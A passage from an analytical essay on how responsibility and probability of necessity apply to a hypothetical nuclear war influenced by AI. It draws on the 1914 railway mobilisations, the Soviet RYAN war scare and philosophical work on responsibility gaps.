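| 45 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 24% |
| 25 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 62% |

The measure helps in judging promises of human control. An officer who presses the button whenever the software recommends it has a share of 0, even if the rules require a person to decide. A defence ministry could calculate the share from its own exercises, and would learn more from the result than from a rule requiring a human to be present.

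The share does not measure whether a choice is informed. A leader who knows that a system is almost never wrong may have good reason to follow it every time, but would then have a share of 0. A leader who decided by coin toss whether to accept each report would have a share of about 62%, the same as one who studied the evidence and rejected half the reports for good reasons. The share is also an average over many decisions, so it cannot measure how much a leader contributed to one launch.

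*Theoretical, Measured, and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2021) later compared the model with people's behaviour in two laboratory experiments. The model's predictions correlated strongly with people's actual contributions and with how responsible they felt. The main exception was that people who were poor at the task relied too little on a system that was much better at it. This gives Singer some support, since it suggests that people do not readily surrender their judgement even when they should.

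### What would settle the point

The missing experiment would put serving or former officials into a realistic simulation of a nuclear crisis and give some of them a false report of an attack. The organisers would randomly vary whether the report came from AI or human analysts, and whether the officials were told how often the source raises false alarms. They would also include independent evidence that the report was wrong, such as a radar that detected nothing. Before anyone gave an order, they would ask each official how likely an attack was, so that they could distinguish officials who believed the report from those who doubted it and launched anyway.

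If officials launched less often when told the true rate of false alarms, that would be evidence that leaders who aren't told it lack a fact that matters to their choice, and so that a launch on a false report is often uninformed. If they launched just as often, it would be more reasonable to treat the decision as a gamble they understood. If the comparison with human analysts showed that false reports from AI and from people were equally persuasive, AI would change the leader's situation only by making such reports more or less frequent.

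Such an experiment would need about 200 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in launches from 10% to 20%. If a team of five made each decision, that would take 1,000 officials per group, far more than any government is likely to spare. Smaller studies could still test parts of the chain, starting with the officers who check a report before passing it up.

Even a perfect experiment would give only a rate across many people, but Hart and Honoré's view requires a judgement about one person. After an actual war, an investigator would want the recording of the briefing, the system's test results and any evidence that contradicted the system's report. The most useful evidence would be what the staff told the leader about the chance of a false alarm. Governments can decide now to keep these records somewhere they would survive.

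## Whether the war would have come anyway: evidence from earlier technologies

A leader misled by software might have gone to war without it. If so, little of the war can be attributed to AI on any view that asks what difference AI made. Two older technologies show how hard it is to determine whether a leader would have gone to war anyway. In 1914, railways affected what European leaders feared and how much time they thought they had. In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union used a computer program to track its strength relative to the United States.

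### How the railways set the pace in 1914

In peacetime, the armies of 1914 kept only some of their soldiers on active duty. To mobilise, a government called up its reservists, who collected their weapons and travelled to the frontier by train. This could multiply an army's size in two weeks. Staff officers planned the timetables long in advance because thousands of trains had to share the same lines.

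Germany expected to fight France and Russia together and could mobilise faster than Russia. Its plan, named after General Alfred von Schlieffen, was to defeat France before the Russian army was ready and then turn east. Every extra day Russia had to prepare made the plan less likely to work. The Germans also needed to capture the railway junction at Liège, a Belgian fortress city, with its bridges and tunnels intact. This required surprise, so some units had to attack as soon as mobilisation began. German mobilisation therefore included an invasion, whereas other armies could mobilise and wait at the frontier.

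Joseph Joffre, the French commander, therefore warned his government that France would lose 10 to 12 miles of territory for each day it delayed answering a German mobilisation. In *The Cult of the Offensive*, Van Evera (1984) estimates that governments detected most of each other's secret measures within 6 to 18 hours and took a day or two to respond, so a state could gain at most about two to four days by moving first.

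Railways also caused a longer-term fear in Germany. Russia was building lines towards the German frontier and planned to enlarge its peacetime army by 40% by 1917. On 7 July 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, said that Germany's position would be untenable once Russia finished its strategic railways in Poland. He was reasoning like the declining state in a commitment problem.

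The crisis began when an assassin killed the heir to the Austrian throne on 28 June. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia and declared war on it a month later. Russia, which supported Serbia, had begun secret preparations on 25 July. It ordered a partial mobilisation against Austria on 29 July and a general one on 30 July. Germany mobilised on 1 August and invaded Luxembourg the same day.

### Whether the timetables made the war

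In *War by Timetable* (1969), the British historian A.J.P. Taylor argued that statesmen who had meant to threaten each other in 1914 found that their armies' plans left no room to stop. The best example is Russia, where the foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, wanted to mobilise only against Austria. The generals told him that they had no plan for this and that improvising one would disrupt the timetable for a general mobilisation. Russia's leaders had to choose between mobilising everywhere and backing down. If Taylor is right, the railways were a major cause of the war, because more flexible schedules would have left time for a settlement.

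Van Evera thinks the more important cause was the belief among Europe's generals that the attacker would win quickly. Railways, like machine guns and barbed wire, in fact favoured the defender. Starting a war to gain a two-day lead makes sense only to someone who thinks the lead could decide the war. Jack Snyder, who studied the same war plans, traced this "cult of the offensive" partly to armies' own interests, since an army that plans to attack can ask for more money and independence. On this account, the rigid timetables were partly a result of the belief, because planners did not prepare options they considered suicidal. The railways were dangerous only in combination with the belief, so correcting it would have removed much of the danger even with the railways still in place.

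The American historian Marc Trachtenberg rejects the idea that the schedules took control away from the politicians. In *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1991), he argued that leaders understood what mobilisation meant and chose it. In Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues' *New Light on 1914?* (2017), he points out that Russia tried to keep its early preparations secret. If its leaders had thought these steps harmless, they could have taken them openly.

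Van Evera explains the secrecy differently, as an attempt to gain a head start. The two explanations are compatible, but Van Evera also has evidence that the Russians did not know how great the risk was. German officials never made it clear that their own mobilisation meant an immediate attack, and Sazonov got the impression that it did not. He apparently also believed that Russia could mobilise without Germany noticing at once, until the German ambassador arrived at his ministry with one of the red posters calling up reservists. Sazonov probably knew that mobilising was a serious risk, but not that it made war almost certain. On Hart and Honoré's view, that would make his choice less than fully informed.

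The railways could have made a difference to the decision for war even if every leader was fully informed. In *"Military Doomsday Machine"?*, Herwig (2011) argues that small groups of leaders, usually five to ten people, chose the war knowing the hazards. He notes that the Tsar and the Kaiser both said no during the crisis until their advisers persuaded them otherwise. This is good evidence against the idea that Europe slid into war by accident. But the Russians who pressed for general mobilisation on 30 July argued that any delay could lose the war before it started, and that argument depended on how fast trains could move armies.

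The most useful test is what Germany would have done if Russia had stopped at partial mobilisation. Van Evera believes that Germany had apparently decided to attack when it learned of the partial order, before it knew of the general one. He therefore calls the role of Russia's inflexible plans "overblown". Trachtenberg draws nearly the opposite conclusion. When Bethmann Hollweg heard of the partial mobilisation, he telegraphed Vienna at 3 a.m. on 30 July to demand that Austria accept negotiations. If he meant it, a settlement was still possible, and Russia's general mobilisation ended that chance. But Russia's inflexible plans made little difference if he only wanted Russia to look like the aggressor.

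Trachtenberg accepts as "largely correct" the argument that the general mobilisation cut off talks that might have succeeded. But he adds that the talks had begun only because Russia's military measures had made the danger of war real. This makes the railways' effect harder to estimate, because monotonicity may not hold. Fast mobilisation could also have prevented a war in 1914 by frightening Berlin into a compromise a few days earlier.

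Other historians think Germany wanted the war. Fritz Fischer argued that Germany would have fought even if Russia had not mobilised, and that its leaders welcomed the Russian order as a pretext. In the forum by Jervis and colleagues, Dale Copeland agrees that Germany preferred a continental war to a negotiated peace, and thinks the order of the mobilisations distracts from this. According to an MIT course handout, Germany learned of Russia's preparations on 27 July, but Bethmann Hollweg did not change course until late on 29 July, which is some evidence for this view. Trachtenberg, however, thinks the Germans believed Russia was bluffing, which would explain the delay equally well.

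If Fischer and Copeland are right, the mobilisation timetables did much less to cause the war, but Russia's new railways may have played a part. On their account, Germany wanted to fight in 1914 because it expected to be weaker by 1917, partly because of the new lines. The railways would then have led to war by making German leaders afraid of the future rather than by leaving them too little time, which is also how AI leads to war in the Fear case.

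### Which war, and by when

Cambridge University Press' *Beginning the Great War* (2014), a discussion among historians, notes that the powers had managed previous Balkan crises without a general war. They already had railways and mobilisation plans then, so these were not enough to cause one. But people learn from each crisis, so a technology that does no harm in one may still make the next one worse. In 1912 Austria mobilised in Galicia, next to Russia, without Russian intelligence noticing. Russian commanders resolved not to let that happen again, which made them less willing to wait in 1914.

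The answer also depends on whether one means Austria's war on Serbia or the wider war that followed. The railway timetables can hardly explain why Austria attacked Serbia, since it wanted to punish Serbia and hoped that Russia would stay out. They do much more to explain why a Balkan war reached Belgium within a week. Van Evera thinks that the fighting might have stayed in eastern Europe if Germany had kept an older plan for a limited attack on Russia alone.

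A claim that a war "would have come anyway" should also say by when, because a longer period gives more chances for war. Suppose a historian concludes that, without the pressure of the timetables, the July crisis would still have led to a general war with probability 60%. The timetables' probability of necessity is then 40%. But if the crisis had passed without a general war, Germany would still have feared Russia, and a later crisis could have caused a similar war. If the chance of that by the end of 1917 was 30%, the total chance of war by then without the timetables' pressure was 60% + 40% × 30% = 72%, and the timetables' probability of necessity for a great war by that date falls to 28%.

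### Operation RYAN and the KGB's computer

By mid-1981 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, had told its officers abroad to look for signs that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. The operation became known as RYAN, from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". American documents often call it VRYAN, with an extra initial for "surprise".

The KGB also set up a unit to run a computer program that was supposed to measure the two sides' relative strength objectively, according to *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The program would give a warning when the Soviet Union had become so weak that striking first might be justified. It combined about 40,000 weighted pieces of data to score Soviet power against American power, which was set at 100. Its designers thought the Soviet Union would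 be safe at 60 and dangerously inferior below 40. By 1984 the Soviet score was 45.

A score like this depends heavily on the weights. Suppose, with invented figures, that the Soviet Union scored 100 for missiles and 40 for its economy. If the two counted equally, the overall score would be 70, above the safe level. If the economy counted three times as much as missiles, the score would be 55, with no change in Soviet strength. The reports Moscow received were unreliable too. Oleg Gordievsky, a senior KGB officer in London who spied for Britain, later said that his colleagues sent alarming reports they did not believe, because Moscow had asked for them.

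The Soviet leaders had reasons to be afraid that were unrelated to the program, including President Reagan's military build-up and the American Pershing II missiles due to arrive in West Germany, which would leave them little warning of an attack. They wanted a program to measure the danger because they were already worried about it. The program may have strengthened their fear by putting a precise number on the danger, but to show this a historian would need to find a decision that changed when the score did.

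The most dangerous moment may have come in November 1983, when NATO held Able Archer, its annual rehearsal of the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union put air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert and flew far more reconnaissance missions than in earlier years. American officers saw some of this and did not respond. The Board thinks this was the right decision, but that the officers made it "out of instinct, not informed guidance".

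The Board read hundreds of documents and held more than 75 interviews. It concluded that Soviet leaders had genuinely feared an American first strike, and that the United States might have unintentionally put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". It criticised two 1984 intelligence estimates for dismissing the Soviet statements as propaganda. It said analysts should have given two figures for each plausible explanation: the probability that it was true and the harm that could follow from wrongly rejecting it. Even if propaganda was the most likely explanation, ignoring a real fear of attack would have been more dangerous than taking propaganda seriously.

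### How near the Soviet war scare came to war

The National Security Archive (2015), a research group that spent 12 years getting the review released, says it shows the scare was real. Sceptics reasonably argue that Soviet leaders had good reasons to exaggerate their fear, since they hoped Western protesters would stop the new American missiles. The Archive's own published documents suggest that some of these leaders were only "rattling their pots and pans". The analysts of 1984 also pointed out that only selected air units had gone on alert, whereas a government that expected an attack should have alerted all its forces.

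The Board replied that the United States had not seen an alert of all Soviet forces since the Second World War, so the lack of one in 1983 proved little. Analysts had also assumed that units they knew nothing about were not on alert. A memorandum that reached Reagan in June 1984 argued more convincingly that the Soviet Union was taking steps too expensive to be propaganda. It had converted tractor factories to make tanks and stopped sending soldiers to help with the harvest. These measures suggest real worry about war in general, but they do not show that anyone expected an attack during Able Archer.

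Some historians complain that studies of the scare rely on "the same scanty evidence", according to the National Security Archive. The Archive itself concludes that Soviet leaders were both posturing and afraid. That seems most likely, but it leaves open how near war was. A leader who fears an attack may wait, negotiate or strike first, and evidence of fear does not show which the Soviet leaders would have chosen. For the earlier calculation, the scare is much better evidence of how often leaders come to believe that waiting may be fatal than of how often they then launch.

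No war followed, so the KGB's programmers and NATO's planners can't be blamed for one. The episode can still change an estimate of how likely war was, though the peaceful outcome is weak evidence of safety. Suppose someone thought the chance of war in such a crisis was equally likely to be 1% or 20%. The crisis would end peacefully 99% of the time in the first case and 80% of the time in the second. After a peaceful ending, that person should raise the probability of the 1% figure only from 50% to about 55%. The details of who went on alert, and why, are more informative than the peaceful outcome.

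### Why a general cause explains so little

Historians have long looked for causes deeper than the quarrel that started a war. When Athens and Sparta went to war in 431 BC, their stated grievances concerned disputes over two cities, Corcyra and Potidaea. The Athenian historian Thucydides wrote that the "truest cause", which people mentioned least, was that Athens had grown powerful and Sparta was afraid.

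Thucydides writes that King Archidamus urged the Spartans to delay, but that they voted for war, more from fear of Athens than because their allies had persuaded them. But Athens had been growing stronger for most of the previous fifty years, and there had been peace for much of that time. The fear helps to explain why the Spartans were willing to fight, and the quarrels help to explain the timing.

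Taylor made a similar distinction in *The Origins of the Second World War* (1961), where he compared wars to road accidents, as Military History Matters' *The Origins of the Second World War by A J P Taylor* recounts. The internal combustion engine and the desire to travel are causes of every car accident, since none would happen without them. But a driver on trial for dangerous driving could not use the existence of cars as a defence. Similarly, the rivalry of independent great powers was a general cause of the Second World War, but historians still have to explain why it began when it did.

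A general cause can pass the but-for test and still explain almost nothing about one event. Imagine a million car journeys that end in ten accidents. None of the accidents would have happened without an engine, so the engine's probability of necessity is 100%. But the engine was also running on the 999,990 journeys that ended safely, so it cannot explain why these ten were different. Suppose the driver was drunk on 1,000 of the journeys, and five of the accidents happened on those. The chance of an accident was then 1 in 200 with a drunk driver and about 1 in 200,000 with a sober one. An investigator of a particular crash wants to know about differences like this.

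The engine explains why there are more car accidents now than in 1800. Similarly, railways may help to explain why twentieth-century wars could spread so fast, which is roughly all that Zwetsloot and Dafoe needed from the example. But a claim that railways caused the war of 1914 has to identify what about them led to war that July but not in 1912. Taylor's explanation based on timetables has this problem, since versions of those timetables existed in the earlier crises. The timetables explain more when combined with what was new, such as Russia's decision to begin preparing early. Saying "AI caused the war" would be as vague as blaming the engine for a particular accident, while a claim that the display counted one satellite twice that night would be specific enough to test.

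### Why historians pick different causes

The philosopher William Dray applied Hart and Honoré's ideas to historians in *Causal Judgment in Attributive and Explanatory Contexts* (1986). Hart and Honoré thought that people single out abnormal events and voluntary acts as causes and treat everything else as background. Dray found that historians do this too, and that they disagree partly because they differ on what is normal or voluntary.

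Taylor and another British historian, Hugh Trevor-Roper, disagreed in this way about 1939. Taylor thought Hitler's foreign policy was normal for a great power, so he looked for the cause of the war in the other powers' failure either to keep Germany weak or to accept its strength. Trevor-Roper compared Hitler with his recent predecessors in Germany, found him far more aggressive, and named his policy as the cause. Dray argues that the choice of whether to judge Hitler's policy against centuries of power politics or against the higher standards of the years after 1918 was partly a moral one.

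Judging whether a choice was voluntary raises the same difficulty. The American historian Norman Graebner blamed the United States for its 1846 war with Mexico. He argued that Mexico could only fight or surrender, and that national honour ruled out surrender, whereas the United States could have increased the pressure, reduced its demands or let matters drift. Dray points out that this argument works only if we accept that honour was a good enough reason to fight. Someone defending Germany could similarly say that, once Russia mobilised, Germany had to attack or lose. Van Evera's evidence undermines that argument, because the German army could defend itself much better than its generals believed.

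Dray thinks that historians who try only to explain events, and leave blame to the lawyers, still have to judge what is normal, because people use the same standards to choose a cause for either purpose. If he is right, a historian's statement that leaders were "the cause" of the war in 1914 is poor evidence that they would have fought without railways, since the historian may simply regard railways as normal and the decision to go to war as abnormal. It is hard to find out what Germany would have done if Russia had stopped at partial mobilisation, but the answer does not depend on anyone's view of what is normal.

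### Records and comparisons for a future war

A historian judging AI's part in a future war would first need to know when the leader decided to fight. Historians can argue productively about the night of 29 July because they know when each telegram left Berlin. For a war involving AI, they would want the time of every warning, briefing and order. If the leader had told the staff to prepare a first strike before the software reported an attack, the report probably made little difference.

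Private records from before the decision would be better evidence than speeches or memoirs. During the July crisis, Bethmann Hollweg said that Germany must give the impression of being forced into war. Afterwards, as Trachtenberg notes, the story that leaders had lost control to military schedules was convenient for politicians in every country. A leader who had wanted a war would have a similar reason to blame the software.

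The historian should also find out which options the leader had and who had prepared them. Sazonov could not order a workable partial mobilisation because his generals had never planned one. If an AI planning system showed a president only two ways to respond, it would matter whether the staff would have offered a third if they had worked without the system, or had already been leaving that option out for years.

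Software can be rerun, which gives investigators a kind of evidence that historians of 1914 cannot get. If investigators had the exact version of a warning system and the data it received, they could correct the fault and run the system again, many times if its answers varied. If the corrected system still reported an attack, the fault was not what misled the leader. If it reported no attack, investigators would still have to judge what the leader would have done without the original report. The best evidence for that would be the leader's decisions in exercises and earlier alarms, especially any in which the system was not in use.

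If fear of a rival's progress in AI led to the war, investigators would have to compare the leader's willingness to fight with intelligence about the rival over several years, since they could not settle the matter by rerunning a program. In December 1912, for example, Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, told the Kaiser that war was unavoidable and "the sooner the better". Russia adopted its great army programme only in 1913 and 1914, so the programme can't have first persuaded him. If a future leader's advisers had been urging war before the rival's AI project began, less of the war should be attributed to the project, even if they often cited it later.

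## Where responsibility and probability give different answers

Two people could agree on every fact about a war, including whether it would have happened without AI, and still disagree about whether to attribute it to AI because they use the attribution for different purposes. A prosecutor needs to know who deserves punishment, and a defence ministry what to change before the next crisis. The table shows what each of the four views implies for the three cases.

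| | Fear case | Information case | Time case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A free and informed choice makes the war the leader's own | The leader | Anyone at fault in building, testing or installing the system, and the leader if he was wrong to rely on it | The opposing leader if launching was a reasonable response, otherwise the leader who launched |
| A foreseeable choice does not end earlier responsibility | The leader, and the rival government if it was reckless | Any careless developer, military or briefer, along with the leader | The opposing leader, and anyone careless in commissioning the guidance |
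| Distant causes count by degree | Mostly the leader's readiness to strike, with AI a minor cause | The leader's order first, then the software fault | Mostly the opposing leader's decision to fire, with AI a minor cause |
| AI's share is the change in probability | AI was necessary (about 100%) | AI was necessary (about 100%) | AI was necessary (about 100%) |

Responsibility and probability give the most different answers in the Fear case. On Hart and Honoré's view, none of the war is attributable to AI, because the leader knew the facts and had three weeks to think. If attribution is measured by probability, AI's share is nearly 100%, because there would have been nothing to strike without the rival's AI project. Both answers can be right, because the first is about who is responsible for the war and the second is about whether it would have happened without AI.

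In the Information case, the answers differ most if everyone took reasonable care. On the two legal views, nobody is then responsible for the war except perhaps the leader, but the software fault is still a cause on the other two views. In the Time case, the disagreement is about the AI guidance. Measured by probability, the guidance counts in full, because half an hour's warning would have prevented the launch. On Hart and Honoré's view, however, the opposing leader's choice to fire is an intervening act between the engineers' work and the war.

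### A threefold risk with nobody at fault

Suppose a company releases a model that translates text and writes software far better than earlier ones. The company has no military customers and breaks no rules. A foreign leader takes the release as a sign that his country will soon fall behind for good, much as American commentators did with DeepSeek R1. In the earlier example, a grave crisis had a 10% chance of occurring in a decade, and a leader who believed that waiting was fatal had a 20% chance of launching. If the release raises the chance of that belief from 10% to 30%, the chance of war rises from 0.20% to 0.60%. In 10,000 such decades, the expected number of wars would be 60, and 40 of them would not have happened without the release, assuming that it prevented none.

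The leaders who order those wars are to blame for them, but it is hard to blame anybody for the tripled risk. Intelligence services may have exaggerated the danger. AI Frontiers argues that exaggeration is likely because analysts can count a rival's ships but not its models' abilities, and because arms races reward alarmist claims. The "bomber gap" and "missile gap" that frightened Americans in the 1950s turned out not to exist. But an honest and competent service could also have alarmed the leader, because the new model might shift the balance of power.

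Philosophers call it a *responsibility gap* when a harm occurs and nobody can properly answer for it. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) lists four kinds that Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguished. There may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain the outcome morally, nobody who can explain it to the public, or nobody in a position to prevent the harm. The best-known argument about such gaps in war concerns autonomous weapons. Robillard (2025) summarises the philosopher Rob Sparrow's version in *Does Terminator Have Rights?*. Sparrow argues that a war is just only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths of the enemy soldiers killed in it. He thinks that neither the programmer nor the commander of an autonomous weapon could do so, and the weapon certainly could not, so he concludes that using one would be wrong.

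This argument is weak when a leader ordered the war. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) defines a gap as a case in which no agent is counterfactually responsible, which roughly means that nobody who took part could have prevented the outcome. If a leader could have refused to launch, there is no such gap for the war itself, but there is still a gap in responsibility for the added risk.

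*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) argues that autonomous AI does not create responsibility gaps, and Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that there is usually too much responsibility rather than too little. On Kiener's account, people are morally answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against harms of that kind, even if they did nothing wrong. The example is Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. He isn't to blame, but it would be callous of him to say that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an explanation and an assurance that he took care. Similarly, in the Information case, careful engineers whose system raised a false alarm would owe the survivors an account of how they had tested it.

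Part of this dispute is about words. Oimann and Tollon (2024) observe that researchers on responsibility gaps often talk past one another because they do not state their assumptions about what responsibility is. Sparrow means responsibility that could justify blame, while Kiener means owing someone an answer, so there can be a gap in the first kind of responsibility without a gap in the second.

Kiener's account works better for the warning system than for the translation model. People who build a warning system have an obvious obligation to prevent false alarms. A software company has no such obligation to prevent a foreign leader from fearing the future, and if it did, nearly every successful inventor would be responsible for somebody's fear. It seems better to accept that nobody is to blame for the added risk and to reduce it anyway. Singer recommends improving defences and teaching political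 and military leaders what AI can really do, and both can be done without blaming anyone.

### A grave fault that hardly changed the odds

Suppose a supplier falsifies the tests of a warning system and a government installs it. During a crisis the system falsely reports an attack, but the leader had decided a week earlier to fight. The probability that he launches is 95% without the report and 96% with it. The probability of necessity is therefore 1/96, or about 1%, and an investigator who looked only at that figure would hardly mention the supplier.

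The supplier could not have known that its system would first fail under a leader who already wanted war. Another leader might have had a 1% probability of launching without the false report and 30% with it, so the same fraud would have added 29 percentage points instead of one. The supplier is at fault for the risk it knowingly imposed on everyone, whichever leader was in office.

The law can deal with this by punishing risk separately from harm. A drunk driver who gets home safely has still committed an offence, and a supplier who falsifies safety tests can be guilty of fraud even if the system never fails. A court could therefore punish the supplier severely without finding that it caused the war. The government should also replace the system to make later crises safer, but it has little reason to think a sound one would have prevented this war.

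### Fewer wars, half of which needed AI

AI might also prevent wars, for example by filtering out false alarms. If 10,000 decades would contain 10 nuclear wars without AI, and AI prevents seven of them but adds three others, six wars happen. That is four fewer wars, but three of the six, or 50%, would not have happened without AI.

The simple formula for the probability of necessity gives

(6 − 10) / 6 ≈ −67%

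A probability cannot be negative. The formula fails because it assumes monotonicity, and here AI prevents some wars. The subtraction uses only the totals, and many combinations of prevented and added wars produce the same totals:

| Wars AI prevents | Wars AI adds | Wars that remain | Share of remaining wars that needed AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 0% |
| 7 | 3 | 6 | 50% |
| 10 | 6 | 6 | 100% |

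Even perfect records of how many wars happened with and without AI could not show which row was true. The general limits in *Probabilities of Causation*, which do not assume monotonicity, allow any probability from 0% to 100% here.

An investigator can narrow that range by sorting the cases into groups. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (Zhang, Wang and Miao, 2025) gives an example with two groups of equal size. With 100 people in each, a treatment raises the number harmed from 10 to 40 in one group and lowers it from 80 to 10 in the other. Overall, it cuts the number harmed from 90 to 50. But at least 30 of the 40 people harmed in the first group would not have been harmed without it, so the treatment was necessary for at least 30 of the 50 harms, or 60%.

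The same method works for the imagined wars. Suppose the main danger in half of the decades is a faulty sensor, and AI reduces the wars in that half from nine to two. In the other half, the main danger is fear of a rival's lead, and AI raises the number of wars from one to four. At least three of the six wars that occur with AI would not have happened without it, so the probability of necessity is at least 50%. It is exactly 50% if AI adds no wars in the first half and prevents none in the second. An investigator who knew that a particular war began from fear of a rival's lead could put the probability for that war at 75% or more.

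The formula can also fail when the people who use a technology differ from those who avoid it. *Probabilities of Causation* illustrates this with an invented lawsuit over a drug. In an experiment, 16 of every 1,000 patients given the drug died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 not given it. The formula gives (16 − 14)/16, or 12.5%. But when patients chose for themselves, two of 1,000 users died and 28 of 1,000 non-users did. The experiment implies that 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if none had taken the drug. The 28 non-users who died account for all of those deaths, so both users who died would have survived without the drug, and the probability of necessity is 100%. Similarly, if the governments most likely to go to war refused to use AI, the share of other governments' wars that were due to AI could be far higher than AI's average effect would suggest.

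For a government deciding whether to use AI, the four wars avoided matter more than the 50%. Removing AI would prevent three wars but bring back seven. Fixing whatever causes the three, if that is possible without losing the benefit, would leave only three wars in 10,000 decades. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a chapter from a US Defense Department institute, Filler (2026) makes the related moral point that commanders do not stay innocent by refusing a tool that would reasonably reduce harm, because they accept harm they could have avoided.

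People whose cities burned in one of the three added wars would still have a legitimate complaint, even though AI prevented seven other wars. Vaccines raise a similar problem because they prevent far more illness than they cause but injure a few people. Since 1988, the United States has run a fund, financed by a tax on vaccines, that compensates people for such injuries without requiring them to prove that anyone was careless. A court that required proof that AI had doubled the risk of war would reject claims from the victims of all six wars that occurred, because AI reduced the overall risk to 60% of what it had been.

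### Full blame for more than one party

Suppose two suppliers each sell a warning system to the same government, and each skips a test that would have shown that sunlight on high clouds can set off its system. If neither system had this fault, there would be 20 wars in 10,000 decades. The number of wars the faults add depends on how the leader uses the systems' reports.

| The leader launches on | Both systems faulty | One faulty | Neither faulty | Effect of repairing only one |
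|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either report | 30 wars | 30 wars | 20 wars | None |
| Both reports, never one | 30 wars | 20 wars | 20 wars | 10 fewer wars |

If either report is enough for the leader, repairing one supplier's system would have changed nothing while the other stayed faulty. If the leader needs both reports, repairing either system would have prevented all ten of the added wars. But in both arrangements the suppliers skipped the same test and didn't know how the leader would combine the reports, so they should be equally to blame either way.

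Kiener quotes the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who wrote that responsibility "is not to be cut up, like a pie". More than one person can be fully responsible for the same outcome, because another person's wrongdoing doesn't excuse one's own. One supplier's carelessness therefore doesn't reduce the blame of another careless supplier or of the president.

It is less clear whether each supplier contributed more in one arrangement than in the other. Kiener reports an argument by the philosopher Sara Bernstein about two assassins. If causing a death means supplying the force that produces it, an assassin whose bullet would kill by itself contributes more than one whose bullet kills only along with another. If causing a death means making a difference to whether it happens, the second assassin contributes more. The measure Halpern describes follows the second idea. It gives each supplier a degree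 of responsibility of 1/2 when either report is enough and 1 when the leader needs both. Kiener thinks such degrees may affect the strength of a person's duty to answer, but not whether the person has that duty.

Llorca Albareda (2025) argues in *Uncovering the gap* that supposed AI responsibility gaps reduce either to the old problem of many hands, in which many people each contribute to a harm, or to the question of whether a group can itself be responsible. The second possibility matters here because the government bought both systems and could have checked whether they shared a weakness, which neither supplier was well placed to do. The government also needs to consider the repairs together. If either report was enough to cause a launch, an official who evaluated the repairs one at a time would find that each alone prevented no wars, and might reject both even though together they would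 prevent ten.

### Punishment, compensation, deterrence and prevention

These examples differ because blame and probability are useful for different decisions. Punishment requires fault, since it is unfair to punish people for what they could not reasonably have avoided. Compensation does not always require fault, as the vaccine fund shows, but somebody has to decide who pays. Even if two suppliers are each fully to blame, that does not determine how they should divide the compensation between them. An equal split would be sensible as a rule about fairness, but it would not measure what each supplier caused.

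The law also limits payments for reasons that have nothing to do with causation. Dray describes a rule in New York under which a person who carelessly started a fire had to pay only for the first neighbouring house, even if the fire destroyed the whole row. Hart and Honoré held that such a rule limits the person's liability but does not change the fact that the person caused the other fires. An AI company might similarly have legal immunity, but that would not change how much the company had affected the chance of war.

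Deterrence depends on both blame and probability. It is meant to reduce the chance of future harm, but it works by threatening people who can still choose to behave differently. Fining suppliers for skipping a test gives them a reason to run it, but fining a company for releasing a translation model that frightened a foreign leader would mainly discourage useful products, unless the company had a practical way to prevent the fear. The threat also has to apply before a nuclear war, because there may be no functioning court afterwards.

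A government can choose what to prevent without first deciding who is at fault. Suppose $100 million could pay for either of two measures (the figures are invented). Repairing a system whose supplier cheated would reduce the chance of war over a decade by 0.01 percentage points. Setting up inspections between two governments that had both behaved well would reduce it by 0.05 points. If there is money for only one, the government should choose the inspections. It can still prosecute the supplier, and if it can make the supplier pay for the repair, it may be able to afford both.

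Dray would resist a sharp division between explaining an event and assigning blame, because he thought that people choose causes by the same standards for both. In one of Hart and Honoré's examples, a peasant says that a drought caused a famine, while officials of a world food authority say that the government caused it by failing to store food. Dray points out that they disagree because the officials expect more of the government, not because they use a different kind of cause.

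His argument about the choice of a single cause is convincing, but officials do not have to choose one to prevent a famine. They can estimate how many deaths food stores and irrigation would each prevent, and pay for both if both are worth the cost. Expectations about how governments should behave do not affect those estimates, although they may affect who should pay.

### Do probabilities excuse leaders?

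A leader who chooses nuclear war is no less responsible for it because AI made the war more likely. If AI had raised the chance of war from 0.20% to 0.60%, a leader on trial would be misusing those figures by claiming that two thirds of the responsibility belonged to AI.

The psychological form of the objection is stronger. Filler worries that AI will become a "moral car wash", in which layers of computation and confidence scores let leaders feel that a technical process authorised the violence. If a system predicts an attack with high confidence, a leader may feel compelled to strike and may treat the software as a "synthetic scapegoat". Public reports that AI accounted for most of the danger could well encourage this feeling, even if their numbers were all correct.

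Filler insists on command responsibility. Under US Navy regulations, a captain is responsible for the ship even while asleep in her cabin, and the Navy may remove her if her crew negligently causes a collision. By the same reasoning, a president who delegates analysis to software remains responsible for deciding when to rely on it. Filler adds that AI systems can record what information people considered and which options they rejected, so they may provide better evidence against a commander than human memory does. Filler therefore attributes any gap in accountability to institutions' choices rather than to AI. This argument is persuasive about who must answer for an order, but it doesn't establish who is responsible for the translation model's effect on a distant leader.

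*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) offers some experimental evidence on whether people shift responsibility to machines. Participants oversaw an AI system with the help of decision support that left them six, four, two or only one possible response. The number of options did not change how responsible they judged the AI and its developer to be. But participants in a study have much less to gain by blaming software than a leader who has started a war.

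### Does blame hide preventable causes?

The opposite danger is that investigators stop looking for other causes once they have found somebody to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human takes the blame for a failure over which that person had limited control, which protects the technology's reputation.

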